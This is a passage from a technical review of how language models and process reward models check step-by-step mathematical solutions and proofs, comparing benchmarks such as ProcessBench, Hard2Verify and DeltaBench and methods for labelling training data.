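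The comparison is biased towards the conclusion that models are better at checking than at solving. Suppose a model writes a ten-step solution and gets six steps right, scoring 60% for solving. If it then judges the solution and accepts every step, it also scores 60% for checking, without having checked anything. If it catches just one wrong step and rejects no correct ones, its checking score is higher than its solving score. Across the whole benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct judged about 61% of the steps correctly, while accepting every step would have scored 58%.

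Verdicts on whole solutions give better evidence, because a judge that always gives the same answer can't do well on both correct and flawed ones. When GPT-5 judged every step and rejected any solution in which it found a wrong one, it passed 36 of the 42 correct solutions and rejected 148 of the 158 flawed ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together wrote only 38 fully correct solutions in 128 attempts, so judging whether a solution was correct seems to have been easier for GPT-5 than writing a correct one. Finding the first error was harder than giving a verdict, since GPT-5 located only about two thirds of first errors even with this more favourable prompt.

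*AdvancedMathBench* also compared how well models write and check proofs, testing 11 models on 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Each model wrote its own proofs and checked 91 model-written ones, and a rejection counted only if it gave the right reason and location. The models that wrote the best proofs were generally also the best at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 means identical rankings). But they also tended to reject more valid proofs, with a correlation of −0.49 between writing proofs and accepting valid ones. As a result, the correlation between writing proofs and the overall checking score was only 0.21.

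GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting wrote the most valid proofs in this comparison, but it accepted only 53% of the valid proofs when checking. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a weaker prover, accepted 99% of the valid proofs but properly rejected only 41% of the invalid ones. The correlations are imprecise because they rest on 11 models and 31 problems, but they fit the results on Hard2Verify, where stronger models differed from weaker ones mainly in catching more errors.

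### Checking one's own work

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both more likely to accept a correct step if they had written it themselves. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. The difference was smaller for GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly every correct step whoever wrote it.

Gemini also caught the fewest errors in its own solutions. GPT-5 caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions too, so those errors may have been the hardest to find, rather than Gemini having a blind spot for its own mistakes. All three models found errors most easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. This supports the idea that ProcessBench scores fall on olympiad problems partly because stronger models wrote those solutions.

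### Newer models on Hard2Verify

Wang and colleagues tested more recent models on Hard2Verify in August 2026, but scored the models' verdicts on every step instead of on the first error. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, about the same as GPT-5's 85.8.

For most of their other results, they used their own prompt, which tells the model to report only specific, well-supported errors. This prompt seems to reduce scores. gpt-oss-120b scored 65.4 with it and 74.6 with the original prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5 with the new prompt and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1 with the original, but because the prompts differ, these scores don't show that the newer model is worse. With the new prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 62.5% of the wrong steps, and about 82% of the steps it flagged were wrong.

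The prompt produces precise objections. One solution in the benchmark claims that every root of rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0 other than r = 1 has absolute value below 1. A model produced the counterexample k = 2, where the left side is (r − 1)(r + 2), so −2 is a root. The rest of that part of the proof depends on the false claim.

Wang and colleagues then combined several checks into what they call a jury. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b list the errors they find without seeing one another's lists, then argue about those errors. A moderator, another copy of the same model, decides who speaks and draws up the final list. During the argument, the moderator sees only what the jurors write, not the problem or the solution.

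This jury scored 82.3, while the best of its three members scored 69.3 alone. Most of the gain came from having several lists of errors, since accepting every error that any copy reported scored 80.2 with no argument among the copies. A majority vote scored only 67.4 because the copies often missed different errors, and the vote discarded those that only one copy had found. Checking all 200 solutions cost $12.35 with the jury and $79.13 with one pass by Claude Opus 4.6.

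### Making a lenient checker stricter

A model checking a solution might accept a wrong step because it fails to detect the error or because its threshold for reporting errors is too high. Zhou and colleagues tested whether they could change that threshold without training the model. They used its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes each token.

The researchers began with flawed solutions that a model had checked 16 times each, sometimes catching the error and sometimes accepting the whole solution. For each check, they recorded the model's hidden state at the blank line just before it judged the wrong step. They averaged the states from checks that caught the error, did the same for checks that missed it, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference to the model's hidden states while it checked new solutions made the model stricter. A similar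 calculation with correct solutions produced a difference that made the model more lenient.

With the best settings for Qwen3-8B on the MATH problems in ProcessBench, the strict adjustment made the model accept a third fewer flawed solutions, and the lenient adjustment more than halved the number of correct solutions it rejected. But applying the same adjustment to every solution improves accuracy on one kind of solution and reduces it on the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a small classifier that estimates from the hidden states whether a solution is correct and chooses the adjustment accordingly.

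On Hard2Verify, this raised the first-error score of FARE-20B, the larger of the FARE evaluators, from 41.5 to 51.1. The model located 37.3% of the errors, up from 28.5%, and also passed slightly more of the correct solutions. Voting over eight checks raised its score only to 42.7. FARE-20B was therefore lenient partly because it tended not to report errors it could find, but it still failed to locate more than 60% of the errors. Qwen3-8B gained less, rising from 29.1 to 33.4 with its thinking mode on.

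### Checking a proof in separate pieces

A proof in a formal language such as Lean is easy to check because a computer can verify every step. Each lemma states exactly what it assumes and what it proves, which ordinary proofs often leave unclear. But formal libraries don't cover every area of research. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, a May 2026 paper by Stanford researchers, proposes a compromise called pseudo-formalization, in which a language model rewrites a proof as modules in ordinary language. Each module has three parts (P, c, π), where P is the list of premises, c is the conclusion and π is the proof of c.

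The rewritten proof also records which modules rely on which others. These links must not form a loop, because the argument would then be circular. Modules can also inherit premises, so a statement such as "let S be a vector space" only has to appear once in a section.

The model then checks each module separately. Its input is the module's premises, conclusion and proof, plus the premises and conclusions of any modules the proof relies on. It assumes those other modules are correct and checks only whether this proof establishes its conclusion. The amount of text in each check stays about the same however long the original proof is. A final call to the model collects the objections, discards trivial ones and matches the rest to steps in the original proof.

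One of the team's examples is a solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO. An early result shows that a certain set S can't contain both d and −d. The proof of a later lemma uses this as if it meant all the nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the early result but has members of both signs. The two statements are far apart in the original solution. The rewritten version places the exact statement of the early result next to the proof that misuses it, and the checker catches the error.

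The team compared pseudo-formalization with direct checking on Hard2Verify, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. Each method ran eight times and flagged a step if any run marked it wrong. Both flagged around 90% of the wrong steps, but pseudo-formalization raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. Its advantage was less clear when judging whole proofs, where it caught more of the flawed ones but wasn't always more precise.

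Rewriting the proof accounts for part of the improvement. A version that rewrote the proof but then judged it all at once did better than direct checking, though not as well as the full method. Because the model may repair or distort the argument as it rewrites it, it then compares the new version with the original and corrects any differences. Leaving out this comparison made the results worse.

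### Errors in research-level proofs

The same team collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later acknowledged a total of 109 errors. With eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, pseudo-formalization found more of these errors than direct checking, but both methods missed roughly 40%. Both also reported several errors per paper that the authors hadn't mentioned. Some of those may be real, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

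Their other test has more detailed labels but is much smaller, with 16 AI-written proofs for research problems in which mathematicians had identified 24 errors. A checker gets credit only if it finds the right passage and correctly explains why it is wrong. A single run of pseudo-formalization with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, while direct checking found 54%. Their false alarm rates were almost the same. The difference is about three errors, which is only weak evidence that pseudo-formalization is better.

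Dividing a proof into pieces won't help if a piece relies on a false statement that the model takes for an established fact. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports this problem in a test on 21 research-level proofs that experts had judged valid or invalid. The hard cases were flawed proofs with false claims about unfamiliar mathematics inside a rigorous-looking argument. The checker also failed to confirm three of the valid proofs. In its test with GPT-5.5, the Stanford team let the model search the web and told it to verify cited definitions and results, which may help it catch such false claims.

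### The first error and the fatal error

The first error in a long proof isn't always the one that invalidates it. If a proof has a slip in notation in step 1 and an invalid deduction in step 6, a checker that answers 1 has found the first error, but correcting it wouldn't save the proof. For this reason, the experts who annotated the 888 proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* read each proof to the end and separated recoverable errors, which need only a small correction or some added justification, from fatal errors, which invalidate the argument. For each invalid proof, they recorded the first fatal error and listed the recoverable ones separately.

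DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 at its highest setting scored highest on this benchmark, at 65.1 and 64.9. Both accepted nearly 80% of the valid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more lenient, accepting 94% of the valid proofs. It properly rejected 35% of the invalid ones, compared with about 55% for the other two.

In the team's error analysis, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of them it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a serious error. Some of those objections might have counted as correct under the stricter standard of Hard2Verify, whose annotators recorded every error, however minor.

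The team also trained its own checker from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which accepted most invalid proofs before training. For training, the team used about 2,000 expert annotations, plus about 1,200 repaired proofs as extra valid examples. It rewarded the model for explanations that agreed with the experts', which worked better than rewarding correct verdicts alone.

On 94 proofs held out from training, the trained checker scored 79.1 with one check per proof and 82.1 with eight checks, any of which could reject the proof. GPT-5.5 scored 70.6. These scores measure only whether a model correctly accepted or rejected each proof, not whether it located the error. The training proofs were for problems from the same benchmark suite, so the checker may have trained on other proofs of the test problems.

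## Long solutions in which the model corrects itself

ProcessBench and Hard2Verify test checkers on finished solutions. In a chain of thought, however, a reasoning model tries approaches, makes mistakes and withdraws some of them, so the first wrong statement may not make the answer wrong.

Suppose a model has to count the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or by 6, and writes this chain:

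- Step 0: Add the multiples of 4 to the multiples of 6, then subtract the numbers that are both.
- Step 1: There are 25 multiples of 4.
- Step 2: There are 16 multiples of 6.
- Step 3: A number divisible by both is a multiple of 24, and there are 4 of those.
- Step 4: The count is 25 + 16 − 4 = 37.
- Step 5: Wait, 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but isn't a multiple of 24. The numbers to subtract are the multiples of 12, and there are 8.
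- Step 6: The count is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33.

The final answer is right. The ProcessBench label would still be 3, the same as for a solution that stopped at 37. Other rules give other labels:

| Rule | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First error only | Wrong | Not judged | Not judged | Not judged |
| Everything after an error is wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Errors can spread and stop | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
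| Each inference on its own | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Monte Carlo hard label (likely result) | Right | Right | Right | Right |

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the first-error rule, as ProcessBench does. Jia and colleagues count everything after an error as wrong, as Uesato and colleagues did, so step 5 gets the same label as the mistake it repairs. Monte Carlo labels would probably miss the error, because a completer that can correct itself would often reach 33 from step 3. Xie and colleagues' filter is meant to catch such cases.

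It is hard to say how often models correct their own errors. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues had a panel of models look for defects in 1,920 reasoning chains that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super wrote for problems from AIME 2026. The panel found at least one defect in 505 of the 1,536 chains with right answers, though nobody checked its findings by hand. Of all the defects, 3.3% were errors that the model corrected before they spread, and 27.4% were long stretches of reasoning on a false premise that it never corrected. The 3.3% is probably too low, because each defect went into only one category. In one published example, a false statement that the model corrected one step later was counted under "unproven assumptions".

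### DeltaBench

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, which tests how well models find errors in 1,236 chains of thought written by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Of these, 562 are in mathematics and the rest are in programming, science and general reasoning. The chains average 4,418 tokens, nearly six times the length of the olympiad solutions in ProcessBench.

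The team split each chain into steps at its blank lines, then had GPT-4 group the steps into sections, each covering one subtask. A chain has 16 sections on average. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates recorded whether each section was useful, contained an error, or reflected on earlier work. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the Chain Breaks* that these labels leave out errors the model may have corrected later, so the mistake about multiples of 24 might go unmarked.

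In DeltaBench, a judge has to list every wrong section of a reasoning chain. The judge's score is the ordinary F1 of precision and recall, calculated for each chain and then averaged. The chains were selected as likely to contain errors, so the benchmark shows little about whether a judge would accept a fully correct one.

| Checker | Kind | ProcessBench | DeltaBench, all subjects | DeltaBench, mathematics |
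|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Other prompted judge | – | 40.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | Other prompted judge | 61.9 | 30.9 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 73.5 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning judge | 83.5 | 28.4 | 24.2 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning judge | – | 27.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | 26.4 | 24.2 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning judge | 87.9 | 19.9 | 16.7 |

The reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones, and the ranking was nearly the reverse of ProcessBench's. o1-mini trailed GPT-4o by 11 points, though it had led by 26 on ProcessBench. The mathematics scores show the same reversal, so the other subjects didn't cause it.

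Every prompted judge did worse on longer solutions. He et al. found that the judges' scores fell markedly between chains of 1,000–3,000 tokens and chains of 4,000–7,000, while PRMs, which score one section after another, were steadier. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) got better results from GPT-4o-mini on DeltaBench by having it check claims one at a time. But length doesn't obviously explain why o1-mini's score fell so much further than GPT-4o's. On Hard2Verify, where solutions are also fairly long, the best reasoning judges kept a large lead.

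Asking judges for every error instead of only the first doesn't explain the reversal either. When He et al. counted only how often a judge found the first error, DeepSeek-R1 still did so less often (29.9%) than GPT-4o (36.9%) or GPT-4-turbo (57.0%).

DeltaBench's scoring may explain more of the results. Wang and colleagues report that its published code counts a section as a target if the annotators marked it as wrong or not useful. About 27% of the reasoning in the chains was redundant, so a judge that reported only real errors would miss many targets. If the original scores came from the same code, this would favour GPT-4o. On PRMBench, GPT-4o flagged the most redundant steps of the three models, followed by DeepSeek-R1 and then o1-mini, and they ranked in the same order on DeltaBench.

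Task format probably mattered too. He and colleagues reviewed failed checks and found that DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview often didn't follow the instructions, and that o1-preview tended to treat a chain as correct without examining it properly. Chen and colleagues later relabelled 13 DeltaBench chains sentence by sentence, this time including errors that the model had corrected. On these chains, GPT-5 had an F1 of 4.4 with a version of the DeltaBench prompt adapted to sentences, and 47.0 with a prompt that required a yes or no for each sentence.

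DeepSeek-R1 also scored 36% lower on its own chains than on those by other models. This can't explain the o1 models' low scores, because they wrote none of the chains.

The PRMs' results depend heavily on the cutoff for counting a section as wrong. He and colleagues first used a cutoff of one standard deviation below the average score. When they instead counted the lowest 5% of scores as wrong, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's result rose from 29.2 to 46.5, above every prompted judge. They consider the higher figure an overestimate because this cutoff forces a PRM to mark a fixed proportion of sections as wrong. The PRM still seems to have some skill, since the section it scored lowest contained an error in 49% of the chains, a measure that needs no cutoff.

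Newer models have made surprisingly little progress on DeltaBench's own measure. Wang and colleagues report 43.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, less than three points above GPT-4-turbo's score from early 2025, although they used a different prompt and left out ten chains. On their own measure, which balances missed errors against false alarms, GPT-5.4 scores 61.8 on DeltaBench and 83.9 on Hard2Verify. Models have improved much more on other tests of error finding, so DeltaBench's labels and scoring probably lower the results. DeltaBench is therefore weak evidence that reasoning models are worse judges, but it does show that a model with a high ProcessBench score may not do as well on raw chains of thought.

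### Errors that spread and errors that stop

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested how existing PRMs handle corrected mistakes. They collected two sets of solutions with right answers, one in which every step was right and one in which the model had made an error and corrected it.

| PRM | Accepted, no errors | Accepted, corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
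| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 79% | 27% |

Yang and colleagues treat the rejections as mistakes. Under the ProcessBench rule, however, every solution in the second set is flawed, so the PRM that accepted 88% of them did worst.

The team proposes two rules for labelling steps that follow an error. "Error propagation" means that a step that builds on the mistake is also labelled wrong. "Error cessation" means that a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is labelled correct.

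In one of their examples, the model has to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. Briana ran 4 distance units in 2.5 time units, a speed of 1.6. In step 5 the model divides 2.5 by 4 instead and gets 0.625, so in steps 6 and 7 it ranks Carla second. In step 8 it rechecks the calculation, repeats the mistake and marks everything as correct. It doesn't reject 0.625 as the value of 4 ÷ 2.5 until step 9, and it then ranks Briana second. Steps 5 to 8 are labelled "wrong" and steps 9 to 11 "right".

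Applying these rules takes a capable model. Human reviewers checked labels from three models and accepted a label only if the model's explanation was also reasonable. They accepted 96.3% of o1's labels, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's. A reasoning model therefore did far better than GPT-4o on long solutions containing corrections, when the prompt supplied the reference answer and explicit rules and asked for a verdict on every step. This supports the view that format and scoring caused much of the reversal on DeltaBench, though persuasive explanations may have led some reviewers to accept bad labels.

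Yang and colleagues used o1's labels to train a 7-billion-parameter PRM. On their test of individual steps, it had an F1 of 82.8 for recognising correct steps, compared with 76.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Qwen model passed 97% of the correct steps, but 37% of the steps it passed were wrong. The new PRM passed 81% of the correct steps, and 15% of the steps it passed were wrong. This test favours the new PRM because its training labels followed the same rules. When choosing among 64 candidate solutions, the new PRM picked one with the right answer on 81.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 77.8% for the next best PRM.

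To test whether labels after the first error help, the team trained another PRM on the same solutions with only the labels up to that error. Its best-of-64 accuracy on MATH-500 was 78.0%, against 79.2% for the PRM trained on all the labels. But when the team added enough solutions to equalize the number of labels, the PRM without the later labels also reached 79.2%, and it did slightly better than the other with 16 or 32 candidates. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, training on all the labels gave one or two more correct answers. The main benefit of the later labels may be that each solution yields more training data.

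Monte Carlo labels work poorly for these chains. When two different completers labelled 1,000 solutions, they agreed on only 79% of the steps, and less as the solutions got longer. Labelling about a million steps this way took roughly 23,000 hours of GPU time, and the resulting PRM was worse at choosing solutions than one trained on o1's labels for the same solutions.

### Where an error arises and where it shows

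An error can also become apparent only several steps after the model makes it. Chen and colleagues describe a 97-step calculation in which the model wrote that it had to borrow from the thousands column but did not reduce the thousands digit. The mistake later produced impossible values, such as a digit equal to 10. Each time, the model went back and adjusted earlier digits, but the original mistake still affected its final answer. A checker reading from the start might accept the borrowing step and mark the step where the impossible digit appears as the first error.

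Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, propose a method for tracing such errors back to their source. They call it PRO, for Progression-aware Reasoning Origin. It requires no training and uses a prompted model in four stages:

1. The model checks whether each block of the solution follows from the problem and the earlier blocks, and whether the next block can rest on it.
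2. If a block follows from what came before but doesn't support what comes next, the model splits the two blocks into smaller pieces and checks them again.
3. The earliest inconsistency that remains marks the place where the error shows.
4. The model compares up to five blocks where the error could have begun. It rewrites each one, checks whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency, and chooses the most likely source.

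In one medical example, the solution makes an unsupported causal claim about diabetes in step 2. Steps 3 and 4 sound plausible, but step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is nonsense because furosemide is a drug and beta cells make insulin. Graph of Verification (GoV), an earlier method that only checks forwards, chose step 5. PRO chose step 2, where the researchers had planted the error.

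The gains on ProcessBench are small. The published results cover only its 400 GSM8K solutions, and the F1 scores below follow from the accuracies in the paper:

| Model | GoV | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 79.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 79.1 | 80.1 |

With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, PRO located 12 more errors than GoV but also rejected 13 more correct solutions. Grade-school solutions are short, so there is little room for an error to occur at one step and show up at a later one. On a structured addition task with planted errors and adjustable length, PRO scored one point below GoV on the shortest problems and ten points above it on the longest (56.5 against 46.6).

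Choosing among possible sources is essential to PRO. Without this final comparison, its F1 with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fell from 79.1 to 57.8. PRO's best result on GSM8K is still below the 90.2 of QwQ-32B and the 93.2 of o1-mini. Those two models had no such procedure, but they could also draw on the later steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues didn't test PRO with either model.

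## Training process reward models on verdicts from reasoning models

PRO makes several calls to a prompted model for every solution it checks. A developer with millions of solutions to check could instead run a strong judge once over a training set, then use its verdicts to train a PRM that takes less compute to run. Labels from a judge can record whether a step is correct, which Monte Carlo labels often fail to do, but they are only as accurate as the judge.

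### Keeping only the labels that agree

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team combined a judge's verdicts with Monte Carlo labels. Their method, consensus filtering, has three stages:

1. Eight completions per step give Monte Carlo hard labels, and the first step labelled 0 counts as the error.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reviews the solution paragraph by paragraph, without the reference answer, and stops at the first paragraph it considers wrong.
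3. The team keeps the solution only if both methods place the first error in the same step, or if neither finds one.

Suppose some completions from each of steps 0 to 3 succeed, but none from step 4 do. If the judge also identifies step 4 as the first wrong step, the solution enters the training set with four steps labelled right and one labelled wrong. If the judge identifies step 3 instead or finds no error, the team discards the solution.

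A filter kept about 40% of 860,000 solutions. A process reward model (PRM) trained on the judge's labels for all 860,000 scored 46.5 on ProcessBench, and one trained on only the filtered solutions did about as well. The judge was not a reasoning model.

For the PRMs it released, the team started with about 500,000 problems with known answers. Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters wrote six to eight solutions to each. The team labelled and filtered these solutions, then used them to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct as discriminative PRMs.

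The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5, far above the result from the 860,000 solutions. Agreement between the labels can't explain the whole difference, because the smaller experiment used the same kind of filter. More data can't explain it alone either, since a PRM trained on the large set with unfiltered Monte Carlo labels scored only 40.2. Perhaps the extra solutions helped only once the filter had removed the worst labels. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many solutions they used to train the released models. (Later papers list about 344,000, which is 40% of the smaller set.)

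### Checks written by a reasoning model

Khalifa and colleagues trained their PRM, ThinkPRM, on the full text of checks written by a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. The model checked solutions from PRM800K up to four times each, giving a verdict on every step until it found an error. The team kept a check only if all its verdicts matched the human labels, it followed the required format and it was no longer than 4,096 tokens.

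Collection stopped at 1,000 checks, about half of them of flawed solutions. One covers a seven-step solution that finds the area of a square with a perimeter of 32 feet. It confirms that 4s = 32 gives a side of 8 feet, that 8² = 64 and that the units are square feet, and accepts every step. The 1,000 checks contain 8,099 step labels, 625 of which mark a step as wrong. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on the checks took 1.5 hours on one graphics processor.

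The table shows F1 scores for verdicts on whole solutions, which aren't comparable with ProcessBench F1. Each cell gives the score on OlympiadBench, then on Omni-MATH.

| Model | Original prompt | Best of three prompts | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 / 67.8 | 77.7 / 76.6 | 87.3 / 85.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 / 55.5 | 65.4 / 69.0 | 73.1 / 73.2 |

Khalifa and colleagues compare the trained models with untrained models given the original prompt, but a better prompt alone achieves part of the gain. For the 14-billion-parameter model, training added 9 to 10 points beyond the better prompt. Much of that could come from more checks reaching a verdict, since about 17% of the untrained model's replies to the best prompt were unusable, compared with 2.3% after training.

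ThinkPRM, trained on 8,000 labels, also scored up to 8 points higher than a discriminative PRM trained on 712,000 human labels. Both started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which could already check solutions, but ThinkPRM could still write out its reasoning, while the discriminative PRM had to give a score directly. The result therefore doesn't mean that the smaller set of labels contains more information.

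ThinkPRM also needs human labels, because its filter compares every check with them. The 8,099 figure doesn't include labels that the team used only to reject checks. When the team ignored the step labels and kept every check whose final verdict matched the answer's correctness, they got 128,000 checks instead of 65,000, but a small PRM trained on the larger set was clearly worse at guiding a search for solutions than one trained on the smaller set.

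### Adding code and relative progress

For GenPRM, Zhao and colleagues replaced the human labels with a modified form of Monte Carlo label. Their measure, relative progress, compares the completer's success rate after a step with its rate just before it:

Pₜ = (success rate after step t) / (success rate before step t)

A step counts as correct if Pₜ is at least 0.8. Suppose the completer succeeds 60% of the time before a wrong step and 20% of the time after it. Pₜ is then 0.33, so the label is "wrong", though an ordinary hard label would usually be "correct". If the success rate on a hard problem stays at 10% after a sound step, Pₜ is 1 and the label is "correct".

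QwQ-32B then writes an analysis of each step and a short Python program to test it. The team runs the program and adds its output to the text before QwQ continues. If the output contradicts the analysis, QwQ usually reconsiders. QwQ finally gives the index of the first wrong step, and the team discards a solution if any of the solution's relative-progress labels disagrees with that verdict. This filter removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples, all from the training problems of MATH.

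The 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.2 on ProcessBench with ordinary hard labels and 75.2 with relative progress. With a threshold of 1.0, which rejects any step that appears to lower the chance of success, it scored only 72.3. The gain from relative progress may be slightly too high, because Zhao and colleagues compared the thresholds on ProcessBench itself.

The programs helped less than the written analysis. With eight votes, the full model scored 80.5, a version trained only on analyses scored 78.8, and one trained only on programs scored 69.6. Stopping the full model from running its programs lowered its score by 0.6 points.

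### Choosing which solutions to label

Labelling a million solutions with a model as large as QwQ-32B takes a lot of compute. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the amount needed by labelling only solutions for which its PRM, ActPRM, gave uncertain scores. ActPRM has several scoring layers on top of one shared model. The layers start from different random values, so they can score the same step differently. QwQ-32B labels a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average score lies between 0.05 and 0.95 or the standard deviation of the scores exceeds 0.005.

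In a trial with 100,000 solutions, ActPRM reached 67.3 on ProcessBench with half of the labels, the same score it reached with all of them. ActPRM then selected 563,030 of 1,061,763 new solutions for QwQ-32B to label. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on these labels scored 75.0. Training Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B further on the same labels raised its score from 73.5 to 76.0.

Duan and colleagues estimate that labelling the Qwen team's data took more than 17 billion generated tokens, and that their own labels took about 6% as many, or roughly a billion. The comparison is rough because the Qwen data isn't public and the estimate is based on the smaller set of 860,000 solutions. A token from a 32-billion-parameter labeller also takes more compute to generate than one from a 7-billion-parameter completer.

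All of these methods except active learning filter the judge's verdicts against human labels or known answers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly says that learned verifiers in general can add detail to a target without changing its original source. This matters for unsolved problems, which have no known answer to compare with.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) relied on repeated checking instead of answers or human labels. Qwen3-32B checked about 64,000 solutions 16 times each. The team took the majority verdict on each step, then chose one check that agreed with the majority on every step. A 14-billion-parameter PRM trained on the result scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 when trained on a single check of each solution.

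The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves, without seeing the model's verdicts. The majority verdict matched their labels on 89% of the steps, and a single check matched them on 76%.

The student scored 66.4 when the labeller saw the reference answer and checked each solution once. Rahman and colleagues found that seeing the answer made the labeller more likely to accept flawed steps in solutions with the right answer and reject sound steps in solutions with a wrong one. The student scored 1.1 points higher when the labeller checked each solution repeatedly without the answer. This difference is small, but it suggests that repeated checks can replace an answer key when labelling problems of this difficulty.

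### Errors that both labellers miss

Filtering for agreement between the judge and the Monte Carlo labels can't remove errors they share. When a solution contains a wrong step but reaches the right answer, Monte Carlo labelling often marks the step as correct. If the judge misses it too, the solution stays in the training set as an example of sound reasoning.

Let m be the chance that Monte Carlo labels miss a certain kind of error and j the chance that the judge misses it. If they miss errors independently, and otherwise find the right step, the share of surviving flawed solutions that have the wrong label is:

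mj / (mj + (1 − m)(1 − j))

When the completer recovers from a wrong step a fifth of the time, m is 83%, as given earlier. If the judge misses 20% of these errors, filtering lowers the share of wrong labels from 83% to 55%. If it misses half, the share stays at 83%. If it misses 80%, the share rises to 95%, because the filter discards most of the solutions in which either labeller found the error. Consensus filtering therefore improves the labels only for errors that the judge catches more than half the time.

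The labellers may also tend to miss the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often different language-model judges err on the same cases. Even on the half of the cases where the judges agreed most, the average correlation between their errors was 0.34, and the whole panel provided only as much evidence as about 2.5 independent judges. Those judges weren't checking mathematical steps, but 16 checks by a single model could easily share errors too.

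There is little direct evidence that PRMs miss the same errors as the models that labelled their training data. The Qwen team's two PRMs found many errors that their labeller, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, missed. On Omni-MATH, the labeller located 36.6% of the first errors when prompted as a judge, while the PRMs located 55.2% and 64.8%. The PRMs were also stricter, passing 83.0% and 78.8% of the correct solutions against the labeller's 90.9%. But on GSM8K, they located 9 and 16 percentage points more of the errors than the labeller while passing about as many correct solutions, so greater strictness can't fully explain the difference.

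Despite these totals, a labeller and the PRM trained on its verdicts could both tend to miss the same type of error. A likely candidate is the missing prerequisite, which most of the judges and PRMs tested on PRMBench overlooked more than half of the time. Checking this would require comparing the two models case by case, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

Tests with deliberately wrong labels suggest that a PRM can tolerate some noise. Jia and colleagues replaced 20% of the correct solutions in a training set with flawed ones that they also labelled correct. Their PRM's ProcessBench score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. But that test doesn't show what happens when the wrong labels all involve the same kind of error, which a PRM could learn to accept.

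### Hard cases lost to the filter

Agreement filters remove a larger share of long solutions than of short ones, because each step is another chance for the labels to differ. If two labellers have a 95% chance of agreeing on each step, independently of the other steps, they will agree on every step in only about 36% of 20-step solutions.

GenPRM's method loses more solutions when problems are hard. With 64 completions before a step and 64 after it, random variation alone can push relative progress below 0.8. For a sound step, this happens about 10% of the time if the success rate stays at 50%, but about a third of the time if it stays at 10%. If QwQ-32B correctly accepts the step, the labels disagree and the filter discards the solution.

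Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, found a harmful effect of this kind outside mathematics. They trained generative models on checks by QwQ-32B, keeping only the checks that matched existing labels. For mathematics, where people had labelled the steps, filtering by step labels left 35,666 checks and filtering by outcome alone left 34,286. Across 14 subjects, where Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had labelled the steps, filtering by step labels left 94,156 checks and filtering by outcome alone left 171,780.

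The step filter also greatly changed the lengths of the solutions in the training data. The generative PRM had done better than the discriminative models in mathematics but performed poorly across the 14 subjects, and Lee and colleagues attribute much of this drop to the change in length. Their generative outcome model, trained on the larger set, did best overall across the subjects. These subjects also had noisier labels and longer solutions, so the filter may not explain the entire drop.

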